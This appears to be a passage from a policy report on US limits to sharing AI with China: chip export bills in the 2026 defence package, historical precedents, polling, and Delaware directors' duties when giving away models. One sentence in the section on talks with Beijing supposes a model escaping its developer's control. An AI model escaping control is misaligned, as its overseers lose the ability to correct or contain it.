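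David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, agreed with a social media post that called the House bill an attack on presidential authority. This constitutional objection is weak, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce and the president controls exports under laws that Congress passed. Khawam has a better objection to the flat ban, which is that it reflects a judgement about the threat at one time and tends to survive through inertia after that judgement is out of date, whereas a review procedure can adapt. Supporters of a ban reply that review is too permissive, and the record of the 300 resolutions supports them.

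The revised version included in the Senate's defence bill on 14 July made the ban temporary. Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) says it affirms Trump's own policy against selling the most advanced chips and extends that policy for 18 months. For less advanced chips, Commerce would have to certify that exports would not reduce American supply, break existing controls or help unauthorised people gain remote access.

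### Tracking, machines and rented chips

Three other bills cover ways in which China gets computing power without buying American chips openly.

| Bill | What it would do | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track the location of advanced chips abroad, and reports of diversion or tampering | 42–0 in the House Foreign Affairs Committee, March 2026 |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict chipmaking machines for China, and apply American controls to their companies if they refuse | Sponsors from both parties in the Senate |
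| Remote Access Security Act | Let Commerce control the renting of advanced chips in data centres abroad | 369–22 in the full House, January 2026 |

The MATCH Act would limit what America's allies can share. Two of the companies it would affect most are ASML, in the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron, in Japan. Even if the Dutch government let ASML sell certain machines to China, ASML would need American permission. The Dutch government has objected. China also protested in July, as Congress moved to put chip measures into the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

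The Remote Access Security Act has become less urgent since November, when BIS used its existing powers to restrict large rentals to Chinese companies. A statute would still matter, because a later administration could withdraw this rule by issuing a new one.

### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

Supporters of chip controls had tried to pass them through the defence bill before. In 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it, and negotiators left it out of the final defence bill.

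Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version of the fiscal 2027 defense bill in July because they opposed Trump's war in Iran. The following week the House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, had agreed to include the chip bills in a large package of amendments, but the whole bill was then delayed until after the November elections.

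That month Jensen Huang stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive for eleven days, after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said there was "a developing consensus" for limiting chip sales to China (The Korea Times, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

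Scott was the last lawmaker whose agreement the negotiators needed. House and Senate leaders had already accepted three of the bills with small changes, according to الاقتصادية's *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* (2026), a report in a Saudi business newspaper. As of 4 December, the final package was expected to contain:

- the AI OVERWATCH Act, with a ban of at least 18 months on selling Blackwell-class chips to China and new limits on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad
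- the Chip Security Act, under which Commerce would require location tracking or stock monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad
- the MATCH Act, in a softer form that lets companies such as ASML service restricted machines in China if they get American permission.

Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, adds that allies would have 150 days to align their controls, and that Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The power to block licences was in Mast's bill but not in the Senate's April bill, so the House may have won that point. The Remote Access Security Act is not one of the three, though the limits on remote access cover part of what it would do.

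Both houses still have to pass the package, and Trump has to sign it. In *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (Marketplace, 2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects him to sign because Trump wants the military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, puts the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures will pass as high as 65% in the same article. Trump could still veto the package, as he did the defence bill in December 2020, though Congress overrode that veto within days.

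The ban would change little in Trump's present policy, because he has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips. Similarly, in 1945 senators demanded secrecy that Truman already favoured. But the ban would take away Trump's freedom to change course, which he has often done on chips. In April 2025 his administration banned sales of the H20 to China, within months it allowed them again, and that December it approved the much faster H200. Under the ban, he could not, for example, offer Blackwell chips in return for Chinese limits on training large models. If the 18 months begin when he signs the bill in December, he would regain that option in mid-2028, about seven months before he leaves office.

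### Chipmakers, AI developers and their lobbyists

Nvidia has the most obvious interest in defeating the bills. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Banks told Huang that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the GAIN AI Act. Huang now said that American companies should come first, and did not recall calling that bill harmful.

Less money is at stake in the short run than one might expect from the lobbying. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter. The company has since stopped selling its licensed H200s there and told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the three months to October. Nvidia is probably more concerned about the future market, which could be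 worth tens of billions of dollars as new chips come out.

AI developers have a different interest, because they compete with the Chinese companies that would use the chips. Anthropic has backed restrictions, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". But developers are divided. In September the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Google as well as Nvidia and AMD, asked congressional leaders to keep the Chip Security Act out of the defence bill. It argued that even the impression of deeper government control would make foreigners distrust American products. Roll Call describes Anthropic as the notable exception among the major AI companies. OpenAI and Google may share some of Nvidia's worries, because they buy large numbers of chips and sell services abroad, or they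 may care less about this bill than about others the group handles for them.

A few days before Mast's committee voted in January, about a dozen conservative influencers posted very similar attacks on the bill within two days. Two posts contained the same typing error, which suggests that they came from a common text. Several of the accounts had links to a public relations firm that had run undisclosed paid campaigns before. Mast blamed Nvidia, but nobody has shown who paid for the posts, if anyone did.

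Advocacy groups concerned with national security and AI safety supported the AI OVERWATCH Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* lists FDD Action, the conservative group American Compass and Americans for Responsible Innovation among the bill's supporters.

The chip bills predated the scandal around Huang, and committees had approved two of them almost unanimously months before it. But early support did not guarantee passage, since the GAIN AI Act had passed the Senate and then been dropped in the final negotiations. The scandal probably helped the chip bills most at this last stage, by making it embarrassing for Republicans to remove them at Nvidia's request. The Gouzenko case had a comparable effect in 1946 on an atomic secrecy bill that Congress was already considering.

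### The satellite law of 1998

Congress has used a defence bill before to reverse an executive decision to share technology with China. In 1996 Bill Clinton moved the licensing of commercial satellites from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which was friendlier to exporters. American companies wanted to launch their satellites on cheap Chinese rockets. After several of those rockets failed, American engineers helped to investigate, and critics argued that their advice would also improve China's missiles.

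In the defence authorisation for fiscal 1999, Congress reclassified commercial satellites as "defense articles" and returned their licensing to the State Department. Clinton disliked the change but signed the bill. The new rules applied to exports to every country, including close allies. European manufacturers began to advertise satellites without American parts, and China launched some of these satellites. A law signed in January 2013 let the president relax the rules but kept the restrictions on China.

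The chip bills' sponsors seem to have avoided repeating the broadest part of that law by making exports to friendly countries easier. The sponsors have less protection against foreign competitors. China had rockets but needed other countries' satellites, whereas in AI it has its own chipmakers. The MATCH Act is partly an attempt to keep those chipmakers from improving.

### NASA's money and the Wolf Amendment

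The Wolf Amendment is a closer precedent for cooperation on AI safety than the chip bills, because it restricts joint work between governments rather than trade. Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman from Virginia, chaired the subcommittee that wrote NASA's budget. In 2011 he added a rider forbidding NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to spend money on bilateral cooperation with China or with Chinese-owned companies. Congress has renewed it in its annual spending laws since then.

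Later versions allow an activity if the agency, after consulting the FBI, certifies to Congress in advance that the activity carries no risk of giving China technology or information with security implications. The agency must also certify that the activity will not knowingly involve Chinese officials directly involved in human rights violations. NASA has used this exception for small projects, such as exchanging data about China's 2019 Moon landing.

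The rider has two large gaps. It covers only the agencies it names and only bilateral work, so NASA scientists can meet Chinese colleagues at an international conference. NASA nevertheless rejected Chinese applicants to a conference in California in 2013, then reversed the decision after Wolf himself told the agency that it had misread the law. As with the criminal penalties of 1946, officials who feared breaking the rule were more restrictive than it required.

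The rider also led to a dispute over whether the White House could hold talks with China. In May 2011 the White House science office spent about $3,500 on meetings with Chinese officials. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, concluded that this was illegal. The Justice Department had already advised that Congress could not use the rider to stop the office from conducting diplomacy for the president. The courts never resolved the dispute.

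This disagreement helps to explain why Congress has restricted chips more than talks. The Constitution explicitly gives Congress power over foreign trade, while presidents have a strong claim to decide whom they talk to. Congress can still refuse to fund a programme. If it wanted to prevent joint AI research with China, it could pass a restriction like the Wolf Amendment that names the Commerce Department's AI laboratories. The Wolf Amendment already covers the White House science office, so a president who wanted a technical exchange would do better to assign it to another agency.

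### Talks with Beijing in 2026

Xi made a state visit to Washington in September 2026. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence" and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Neither step gave China chips or model weights.

Democrats attacked Trump that week over China's access to technology. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, accused him of being the first president to negotiate away export controls, and wanted to keep both advanced AI software and hardware from China. Warren said that Congress should set chip policy by law and that Huang should be "nowhere near the negotiating table". A White House spokesman answered that the same Democrats had done nothing while Biden let critical technology go abroad. Republican senators had already agreed to put the chip bills into the defence package. Roll Call's report of the exchange mentions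 no demand from either party to call off talks on AI risks.

That is only weak evidence that Congress approves of such talks, since members may have thought them harmless or had more useful things to attack. But Congress has a longer record of tolerating them. It did not try to undo the May 2024 talks in Geneva, where American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks, or the agreement between Biden and Xi that November that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. None of the three bills in the defence package would stop a dialogue or close an incident channel.

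Trump later rejected the idea of working with China on AI safety, though no statute required him to. The president's own view has limited this kind of offer more than American law has, and a friendlier Congress would not have changed his view.

A president who wanted to cooperate might face more opposition from Congress as the talks became more technical. A warning that a model has escaped its developer's control reveals little, but an explanation of how it escaped might show China how to build a model with the same abilities. A joint test of safety methods would bring American and Chinese researchers into direct contact. Senators objected to this kind of scientific exchange in 1945.

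Congress has limited what the armed forces may share with China. Under a provision of the defence authorisation for fiscal 2000, the Pentagon may not hold exchanges with the Chinese military that would create a security risk by exposing that military to any of a dozen subjects, including nuclear operations, surveillance and advanced logistics. The law exempts search and rescue and humanitarian work, and the two militaries have continued to meet to discuss how to avoid collisions at sea and in the air. A similar list for AI could protect an incident channel by making clear what officials may say on it, but its supporters would first have to persuade Congress to specify in law what China may be told.

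## Public opinion as a limit, in 1945–1947 and today

Voters cannot veto an agreement to share a technology, so public opinion limits a leader only if the public holds a view on the kind of sharing in question and officials expect that acting against it would lose them votes or approval, or cause trouble with Congress. A large majority in a poll satisfies only the first condition. Officials can ignore a majority that cares more about other issues, and they can also hold back because of a public view they have only imagined.

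In 1945 most Americans wanted to keep the secret of the atomic bomb. Officials knew this, but most of them wanted to keep the secret too. Today most Americans oppose selling the best AI chips to China, but President Trump has allowed sales of fairly advanced ones.

### Majorities for secrecy, 1945–1946

In August 1945, the month of the Hiroshima bombing, Gallup first asked Americans whether the United States and England should keep "the secret of making atomic bombs" to themselves or let the Security Council of the new United Nations control it. Some later versions of the question left England out. The results below come from *The Quarter's Polls* (Jackson, 1946), a compilation of national surveys, and *The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989), a dissertation on public opinion and arms control.

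| Gallup poll | Who would keep the secret | Keep it | Put it under the Security Council | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1945 | US and England | 73% | 19% | 8% |
| October 1945 | US and England | 64% | 24% | 12% |
| October 1945 | US | 71% | 17% | 12% |
| April 1946 | US | 68% | 25% | 7% |
| October 1946 | US | 75% | 18% | 7% |

This majority is strong and steady, but it is poor evidence on whether Americans wanted to help Britain, because Gallup never offered that choice. In an October 1945 poll, the National Opinion Research Center (NORC) told people that the United States, England and Canada already knew how to make the bomb, then asked about sharing the secret with the other United Nations. 72% wanted to keep it. Neither organisation asked whether Britain should get American plant designs, which Attlee wanted.

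Americans did not feel generous towards Britain in general. In Gallup polls that Jackson reprints, 60% disapproved of a large loan to England, the same share that disapproved of one to Russia.

### A secret that would not last

Most of the people who wanted to keep the secret expected other countries to develop the bomb anyway. In October 1945, 65% told Gallup that other nations would develop atomic bombs, and only 22% thought the United States could keep the secret. In a *Fortune* survey published the next month, about 66% expected another country to have the bomb within about five years, even without American help. Wanting secrecy and expecting it to fail can be consistent, since a lead of a few years may be worth protecting.

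Many of the same people also supported international control, which is harder to explain. In September 1945, NORC asked whether the country should rely more on making better atomic bombs than anyone else, or on a world organisation's ability to prevent any country from using them. The world organisation was chosen by 48%, and better bombs by 43%. By March 1946, 72% wanted the organisation to pass and enforce a law against making atomic bombs, and 75% wanted international inspectors who could search any property in any country.

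In 1947 NORC asked whether people would favour international control if, once the system was set up, it meant each of the following five things. Graham gives the results, along with those from October 1949, just after Truman announced the first Soviet test.

| What control would require | February 1947: favour / oppose | October 1947: favour / oppose | October 1949: favour / oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
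| Letting UN inspectors check every country | 67% / 19% | 79% / 14% | 77% / 13% |
| Stopping the production of atomic bombs | 53% / 33% | 59% / 31% | 68% / 22% |
| Placing atomic factories under an international agency | 51% / 31% | 55% / 33% | 54% / 30% |
| Giving the agency all the information it needs | 40% / 44% | 41% / 48% | 45% / 40% |
| Destroying existing bombs | 39% / 49% | 40% / 52% | 57% / 32% |

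In 1947, then, more Americans would have handed over the factories than the information. This makes little sense as policy, because an agency could not run the factories without the information. It makes more sense if people thought of the secret as a formula that a foreigner could take home and keep, while a factory would stay in Tennessee.

Eberhart (1947) gives the best evidence that people thought this way. In the study it reports, done for the Social Science Research Council, interviewers questioned Americans in June and August 1946, before and after the bomb tests at Bikini, and let them explain their answers. About 98% had heard of the atomic bomb, but a third could not say even roughly what the United Nations was for. Those who knew were overwhelmingly against giving it control of the bomb, and most of them took the proposal to mean giving the secret to other countries. Many had just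 said that other countries would soon have the bomb anyway, but did not connect the two answers.

Eberhart also found that people favoured international cooperation in general but opposed it in particular cases. They accepted that the United Nations should settle disputes between the United States and other countries, yet their main complaint about American diplomacy was that the government was "giving in" too much.

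The word "secret" probably made people more likely to oppose sharing, since it suggests a single thing that one either keeps or loses. Truman had told Congress on 3 October 1945 that the essential theory was already widely known. Time wrote that this "changed everything", but it also described the public as stridently against any real surrender of the American lead in making bombs. None of the main polls distinguished published physics from plant designs, so they don't show whether the public would have accepted the exchange of scientists that Vandenberg and his colleagues opposed in December.

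By October 1949 a small plurality of Americans was willing to give the information to an international agency. NORC had changed the wording of its question to stress that all other countries would have to do the same, which may explain some of the shift. The Soviet Union also had the bomb by then, so the United States had less secret information to give away.

### Did officials expect to pay?

Few Americans were thinking about atomic control. When Gallup asked in October 1945 what the country's most important problem would be in the next year, 42% named jobs, 32% named strikes and labour troubles, and 2% named controlling the atomic bomb. Half of the people in Eberhart's study said they were not at all worried about the bomb. Truman's approval stood at 82%. On these figures, he could have started a modest scientific exchange with little risk at the polls.

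Opponents could make any offer politically harder by describing it as giving away the secret of the atomic bomb. Graham recounts that after Stimson presented the cabinet with his proposal to approach Russia, someone leaked to the press that its supporters wanted to share the secret. Truman denied that anyone had suggested this, but from then on advocates of international control had to begin by explaining what they were not proposing.

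Senior officials paid attention to polls. According to Graham, polling on the secret came up at that cabinet meeting. In December 1945, the month of the Moscow conference, NORC ran a confidential overnight survey at Byrnes's personal request. In one question, it asked people to suppose that Russia would admit inspectors only if the United States and other countries first told the world organisation all they knew about atomic bombs. Graham reports that opposition prevailed whenever pollsters combined sharing with a popular idea such as inspection.

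Baruch, who presented the American plan in 1946, used polls most carefully. He expected no agreement, but told an aide who wanted to end the talks that they must continue "until the people generally come to the opinion we have". That autumn, polls showed growing support for making bombs and growing distrust of the Soviet Union, and Baruch got permission to end the talks by the end of the year. Public opinion had kept him in negotiations, rather than holding him back from them as is usually assumed, because he thought leaving talks that voters still supported would be politically damaging.

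There is less evidence about the senators. Graham argues that public support for inspection strengthened Vandenberg's position, but does not show that Vandenberg relied on polls. Politicians can judge the public's mood without polls, though not always correctly. When the Soviet Union tested its bomb in 1949, American officials expected public hysteria that never came, and Graham thinks this mistake was a major reason they decided to build more atomic weapons and a hydrogen bomb.

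Truman knew that the public clearly opposed sharing the secret of the atomic bomb, but this opposition hardly constrained him because he did not want to share it either. He wrote in his memoirs that turning the bomb over to Russia was "not a matter for discussion". Graham takes this as a sign that overwhelming public opinion had removed the option from consideration, but a president who agreed with the public could just as naturally have written it.

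### What 500 surveys can show about cause

Graham compared more than 500 surveys from 1938 to 1988 with the history of four attempts at arms control: the 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy, the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) with the accompanying Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and SALT II. He followed each attempt through four stages, from reaching the president's agenda to being carried out. To judge whether public opinion had influenced a decision, he checked whether the two agreed, whether the opinion came first, and whether documents showed that officials had taken it into account.

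He concluded that influence depends on the size of the majority:

- Below 50%, public support rarely matters.
- At 50–59%, a popular president can defy the majority, but gives opponents an opening.
- At 60–69%, the public can prevail even over powerful officials.
- At 70–79%, it also deters opponents from challenging the decision.
- At 80% or more, it sweeps all opposition away.

This kind of matching is good at ruling out claims about public opinion. Graham found that Americans' views on atomic control changed slowly and mostly in one direction, whereas scholars had long argued that their views on foreign policy swing wildly with the national mood. He also found no sign that the general public copied the opinions of people who followed the subject closely.

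Causation is much harder to establish, and the timing in Graham's own atomic case is a problem. He credits public support of 70% or more with putting international control on Truman's agenda, over the objections of most of the cabinet. Truman announced the talks on 3 October 1945, but the polls Graham cites for that level of support date from December 1945 and March 1946. In September, a NORC poll found only 48% in favour of relying on a world organisation, and 54% in favour of letting it ban atomic bombs and send detectives to enforce the ban. On Graham's scale, neither level of support should have been enough to overcome the cabinet's opposition. Pressure from Attlee, which Truman acknowledged in his memoirs, is a simpler explanation.

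The test ban raises a similar doubt. According to Graham, Kennedy had already decided to negotiate a limited ban with the Soviet Union when he learned how strongly the public supported a ban.

Graham's thresholds also depend on each issue having one level of support, but a change of wording can move an issue from one of his categories to another. In February 1950, 49% of Americans told Gallup that the country should try again for an atomic agreement with Russia before trying to make a hydrogen bomb. After Truman announced that he would build the bomb, 69% said the country should try for an agreement covering both atomic and hydrogen bombs. Graham treats this as a dramatic change of attitude, but someone who wanted both the hydrogen bomb and the talks could have answered no to the first question and yes to the second without changing their mind.

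All four proposals reached the president's agenda. A fair test of whether the public can put an issue on that agenda would also include popular proposals that never reached it.

### What Americans say about sharing AI

The clearest recent result on sharing comes from the American Compass AI and China Survey, for which YouGov surveyed 1,000 registered voters from 1 to 5 May 2026. After hearing arguments for each side, 58% wanted to prohibit all AI chip sales to China, 33% would allow only less advanced chips, and 9% would allow the most advanced. American Compass campaigns for a complete ban, so its choice of arguments may be biased. Still, the wording would have to be very slanted to produce a ten-to-one majority against selling the most advanced chips.

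The closest question about AI models comes from an older survey of 1,040 people, taken before the 2024 election and described in Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI*. It found that 63% of voters thought exporting powerful AI models to adversaries like China should be illegal, while 14% disagreed. Pollsters seem to have asked much less about giving model weights to an ally or an international laboratory, so, as in 1945, nobody really knows what voters think about sharing with Britain.

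Most people still want to cooperate with China in some way. In the same YouGov survey, 66% wanted Trump to seek a deal for more economic cooperation at his coming summit with Xi, and 12% wanted a hard line. Even among the strongest "China hawks", who saw China as a rival or adversary and opposed both Chinese investment and chip exports, 55% preferred cooperation and 24% a hard line. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project also found majority support for developing AI in cooperation with other countries.

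Support falls as cooperation becomes more specific, much as Eberhart found in 1946. About seven in ten Republicans want to limit the number of Chinese students in the United States, according to OPB's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (2026). A president who proposed bringing Chinese AI researchers into American laboratories would probably meet the same reluctance.

### Slowing down, and falling behind

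A leader might also offer to slow its own development in return for similar restraint from others. In a national poll published in October 2026, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

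Public support for restricting AI depends on what people think they would give up. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a survey of 2,702 registered voters from 3 to 7 April 2026, in which a majority preferred stricter rules even if this might cost the United States its lead over China. But in a Politico poll that September, people split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind, although 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (quoted in Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). The wording may explain the whole difference, since "stricter rules" is a milder phrase than "slow down".

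In June, the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight different ways for its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026). *The AI Safety Majority*, also from the institute, reports that support ranged from 59% to 78%. A majority favoured oversight in every version, but on Graham's scale a popular president should be free to ignore 59% support, while 78% should silence the opposition.

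People also disagree about which country is ahead. In a late June survey of 3,488 adults, reported in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), only 12% thought the United States was more advanced than China in developing AI, 36% thought China was ahead, and 33% were not sure. Yet American Compass told people that the United States was far ahead in chips before asking its question about them. Voters who believe China already leads may answer differently about protecting an American lead.

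### A weaker limit than in 1945

Views on AI are less settled than views on the atomic secret were. Graham found that opinion on atomic control usually differed by less than ten percentage points between parties, regions, age groups and sexes. In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI, and Americans over 64 were more than twice as likely to think so as those under 30. Gallup (2026) found that general attitudes towards AI, after improving for two years, became less positive in 2026, particularly among young adults. Support for stricter rules has lasted longer, since Swartz reports a majority for them in March 2025 as well.

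Trump has not acted as if he fears these majorities. He opposes slowing AI development because he thinks China would gain an advantage. BIS opened the way to H200 sales in January 2026, though nothing in the polls suggests most voters wanted this. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of adults disapprove of his handling of AI, but few Americans think either party is better on the issue, so an unhappy voter has no obvious alternative. The chip bills in Congress do match majority opinion, but a House committee had approved the main one more than three months before the YouGov survey.

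It is not clear that voters follow politicians either. Most Americans already wanted to keep the atomic secret in August 1945, four months before the senators protested to Byrnes. Research that Graham cites found that even popular presidents move opinion by only about 5 to 10 points. Republicans may have picked up Trump's belief in an AI race, or he may be repeating theirs. They have not followed him on chips, since 67% wanted to prohibit all sales to China, compared with 50% of Democrats.

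Public opinion could still become a tighter limit if opponents made voters angry about a particular offer. A joint safety project with China might be fairly popular as a general idea. But if an opponent described it as giving American AI to the Chinese army, its supporters would have to start by explaining what they were not proposing, as Stimson's supporters did.

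## What company directors may give away

Public opinion and votes in Congress limit what a government can offer, but private companies own the leading American AI models. Delaware law, which governs most large American companies, lets directors give away quite a lot if they have a business reason. This is more freedom than many people expect, because they believe directors must maximise profits for shareholders and so could not share a model for free. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), who must also weigh the interests of the public, can probably give away more, but no board can simply hand over the whole company.

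### Care, loyalty and waste

The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves properly before deciding. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the corporation and its shareholders, rather than for themselves. A director who was about to be hired by a laboratory would have a loyalty problem if they voted to give it model weights.

Judges seldom second-guess directors who meet both duties. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that the directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. A shareholder who sues has to rebut that presumption by showing a conflict of interest, bad faith or gross negligence. If the shareholder fails, the decision stands as long as it had some rational business purpose, even if it turned out badly. If the shareholder succeeds, the directors usually have to prove that the transaction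 was fair to the company.

The rule does not protect waste, an exchange so one-sided that no person of ordinary, sound judgement would think the company got enough in return. Shareholders can approve waste only if all of them agree.

Delaware allows corporations to donate for charitable, scientific and educational purposes, so a gift is not automatically waste. Courts ask whether its size was reasonable. In *Theodora Holding Corp. v. Henderson* (1969), a Delaware judge upheld a gift of about $528,000 to a charitable foundation by a company with a yearly income of about $19 million. The gift was less than 3% of one year's income, whereas a frontier model might be a large part of its developer's assets.

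Directors take little personal risk when they decide to give away company assets. Delaware lets a company adopt a charter clause that frees its directors from paying damages for careless decisions, though not for disloyal ones. A shareholder who objects to a gift would therefore do better to seek an injunction before it happens. Speed would matter a great deal with model weights, because a court could not recover them once they had been shared.

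### Ford, Craigslist and Revlon

*Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919) is usually cited for the view that directors must maximise profit. Henry Ford, who held 58% of the company, stopped paying special dividends although the company had a surplus of nearly $112 million. He wanted to build a new plant and cut the price of a car from $440 to $360. The Dodge brothers, who owned 10% and were building a rival car company, sued. Ford testified that he had made enough money and wanted to spread the benefits of industry to as many people as possible. The Michigan Supreme Court held that a business corporation exists primarily for its shareholders' profit and ordered a dividend of about $19 million.

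The same court let Ford build the plant, because judges "are not business experts". He might also have kept the dividend money if he had argued, probably correctly, that cheaper cars would sell in greater numbers. The case is also from Michigan, so it does not bind a Delaware court.

The Delaware case closest to a company giving its product away is *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). Craigslist charged for only a few kinds of advertisement and let people post most of the others for free. According to Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, eBay bought 28.4% of the company in 2004. After eBay started a competing site, Craigslist's two controlling shareholders, Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster, adopted three measures against it:

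- a "poison pill", which would have made it very costly for eBay to buy more shares or sell its stake as a block
- an issue of new shares that reduced eBay's stake
- a staggered board, which stopped eBay from electing a director on its own

Craigslist's directors defended the poison pill as protection for the company's culture of public service. The judge cancelled the pill and the share issue but upheld the staggered board. He wrote that directors who choose the for-profit form must promote the company's value for its shareholders. *The eBay Decision* (Voss, 2010) calls the ruling Delaware's first on whether a company may use a pill to protect a culture unconnected to any effort to promote shareholder value.

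However, eBay had not asked the court to make Craigslist charge for its advertisements, and the judge did not order it to. The two men lost because they used the company's powers against another shareholder while saying they did not aim to make the company more valuable. A board that gave away a model and treated all its shareholders alike would be in a better position, provided it did not say that the gift had no business purpose.

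The strictest duty applies when a company is up for sale. In *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), Revlon's board favoured one bidder partly because it promised to protect holders of the company's debt. The Delaware Supreme Court held that once a sale had become inevitable, the directors' job was to get shareholders the best price. This duty covers a sale of control or a break-up of the company. It does not apply when a company licenses a model, publishes it or gives a copy to a laboratory, because the company's ownership does not change.

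### What a public benefit corporation changes

Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires the board of a public benefit corporation (PBC) to balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the company's charter. A PBC's board can treat helping outsiders as an aim in itself, while an ordinary board may help them only if it can connect this to the company's value.

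The statute also protects the directors who do the balancing. They count as having met their fiduciary duties if they were informed and disinterested and their decision was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

This protection got its first serious test in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, which a Delaware judge decided on 29 July 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (Glover and Korn, 2026) describes the case. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, was running out of cash. Two of its lenders offered new money in return for the right to turn about $109 million of debt into shares at $2.25 each, when investors had paid $15.50 a share in 2021. The deal could raise the lenders' stake from about 25% to 85%. Holders of more than half the stock objected and demanded a vote, but the company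 never held one. Some of them sued, and the judge dismissed the case.

The judge held that *Revlon*'s duty to put the sale price first cannot apply to PBC directors, because it conflicts with their duty to balance. This is a strong result for the directors, but the shareholders had weakened their own case by conceding that the directors who approved the deal had no conflict and had not been grossly negligent. The judge left open whether courts should examine sales of PBCs more closely than ordinary decisions, and a higher court could still disagree with his ruling. MPower also received money it urgently needed. A board that gave away a model would find it harder to answer a charge of waste, since the test is whether the company got nothing at all in return.

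Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. PBC directors owe no duty to the people who would benefit from the company's mission, so nobody outside the company could use this law to make Anthropic share a model. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At a company worth $1 trillion, they would need $20 billion in shares if the company were unlisted and $2 million if it were listed.

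### Who controls the four companies

| Company | Legal form | Who chooses most of the directors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC | A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | PBC, listed | The Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Alphabet | Ordinary corporation, listed | Shareholders, with about half the votes held by Larry Page and Sergey Brin |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation, listed | Shareholders, with a majority of the votes held by Mark Zuckerberg |

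In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI left the details to later agreements.

This promise would be very hard to enforce. The charter is a public statement of principles, not the certificate of incorporation that legally defines the company's purpose. No rival signed it, and OpenAI would judge for itself whether a project was safe enough and close enough to success. Still, directors who wanted to keep the promise could cite the charter as evidence that investors had fair warning.

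State officials have more power over OpenAI than the charter does. The company first proposed to end its nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware and California had a say because the nonprofit held charitable assets. In October 2025 they accepted a plan that turned the business into a public benefit corporation but left the nonprofit in control. The nonprofit can appoint and remove the corporation's directors, and its safety committee can stop a product's release, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.

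The most important condition for sharing requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. The attorneys general did not settle whether helping a safer rival would count as a safety question or a commercial one. If it were a safety question, the directors would have to ignore the cost to investors; otherwise they would balance investors' interests against the mission as usual. Critics doubt that any of this matters in practice. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

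Anthropic's charter commits it to the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company listed in November 2026, describes how control is divided between the founders and a trust. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects and can remove a majority of the board. The seven founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither the trust's share nor the founders' special share carries a right to profits.

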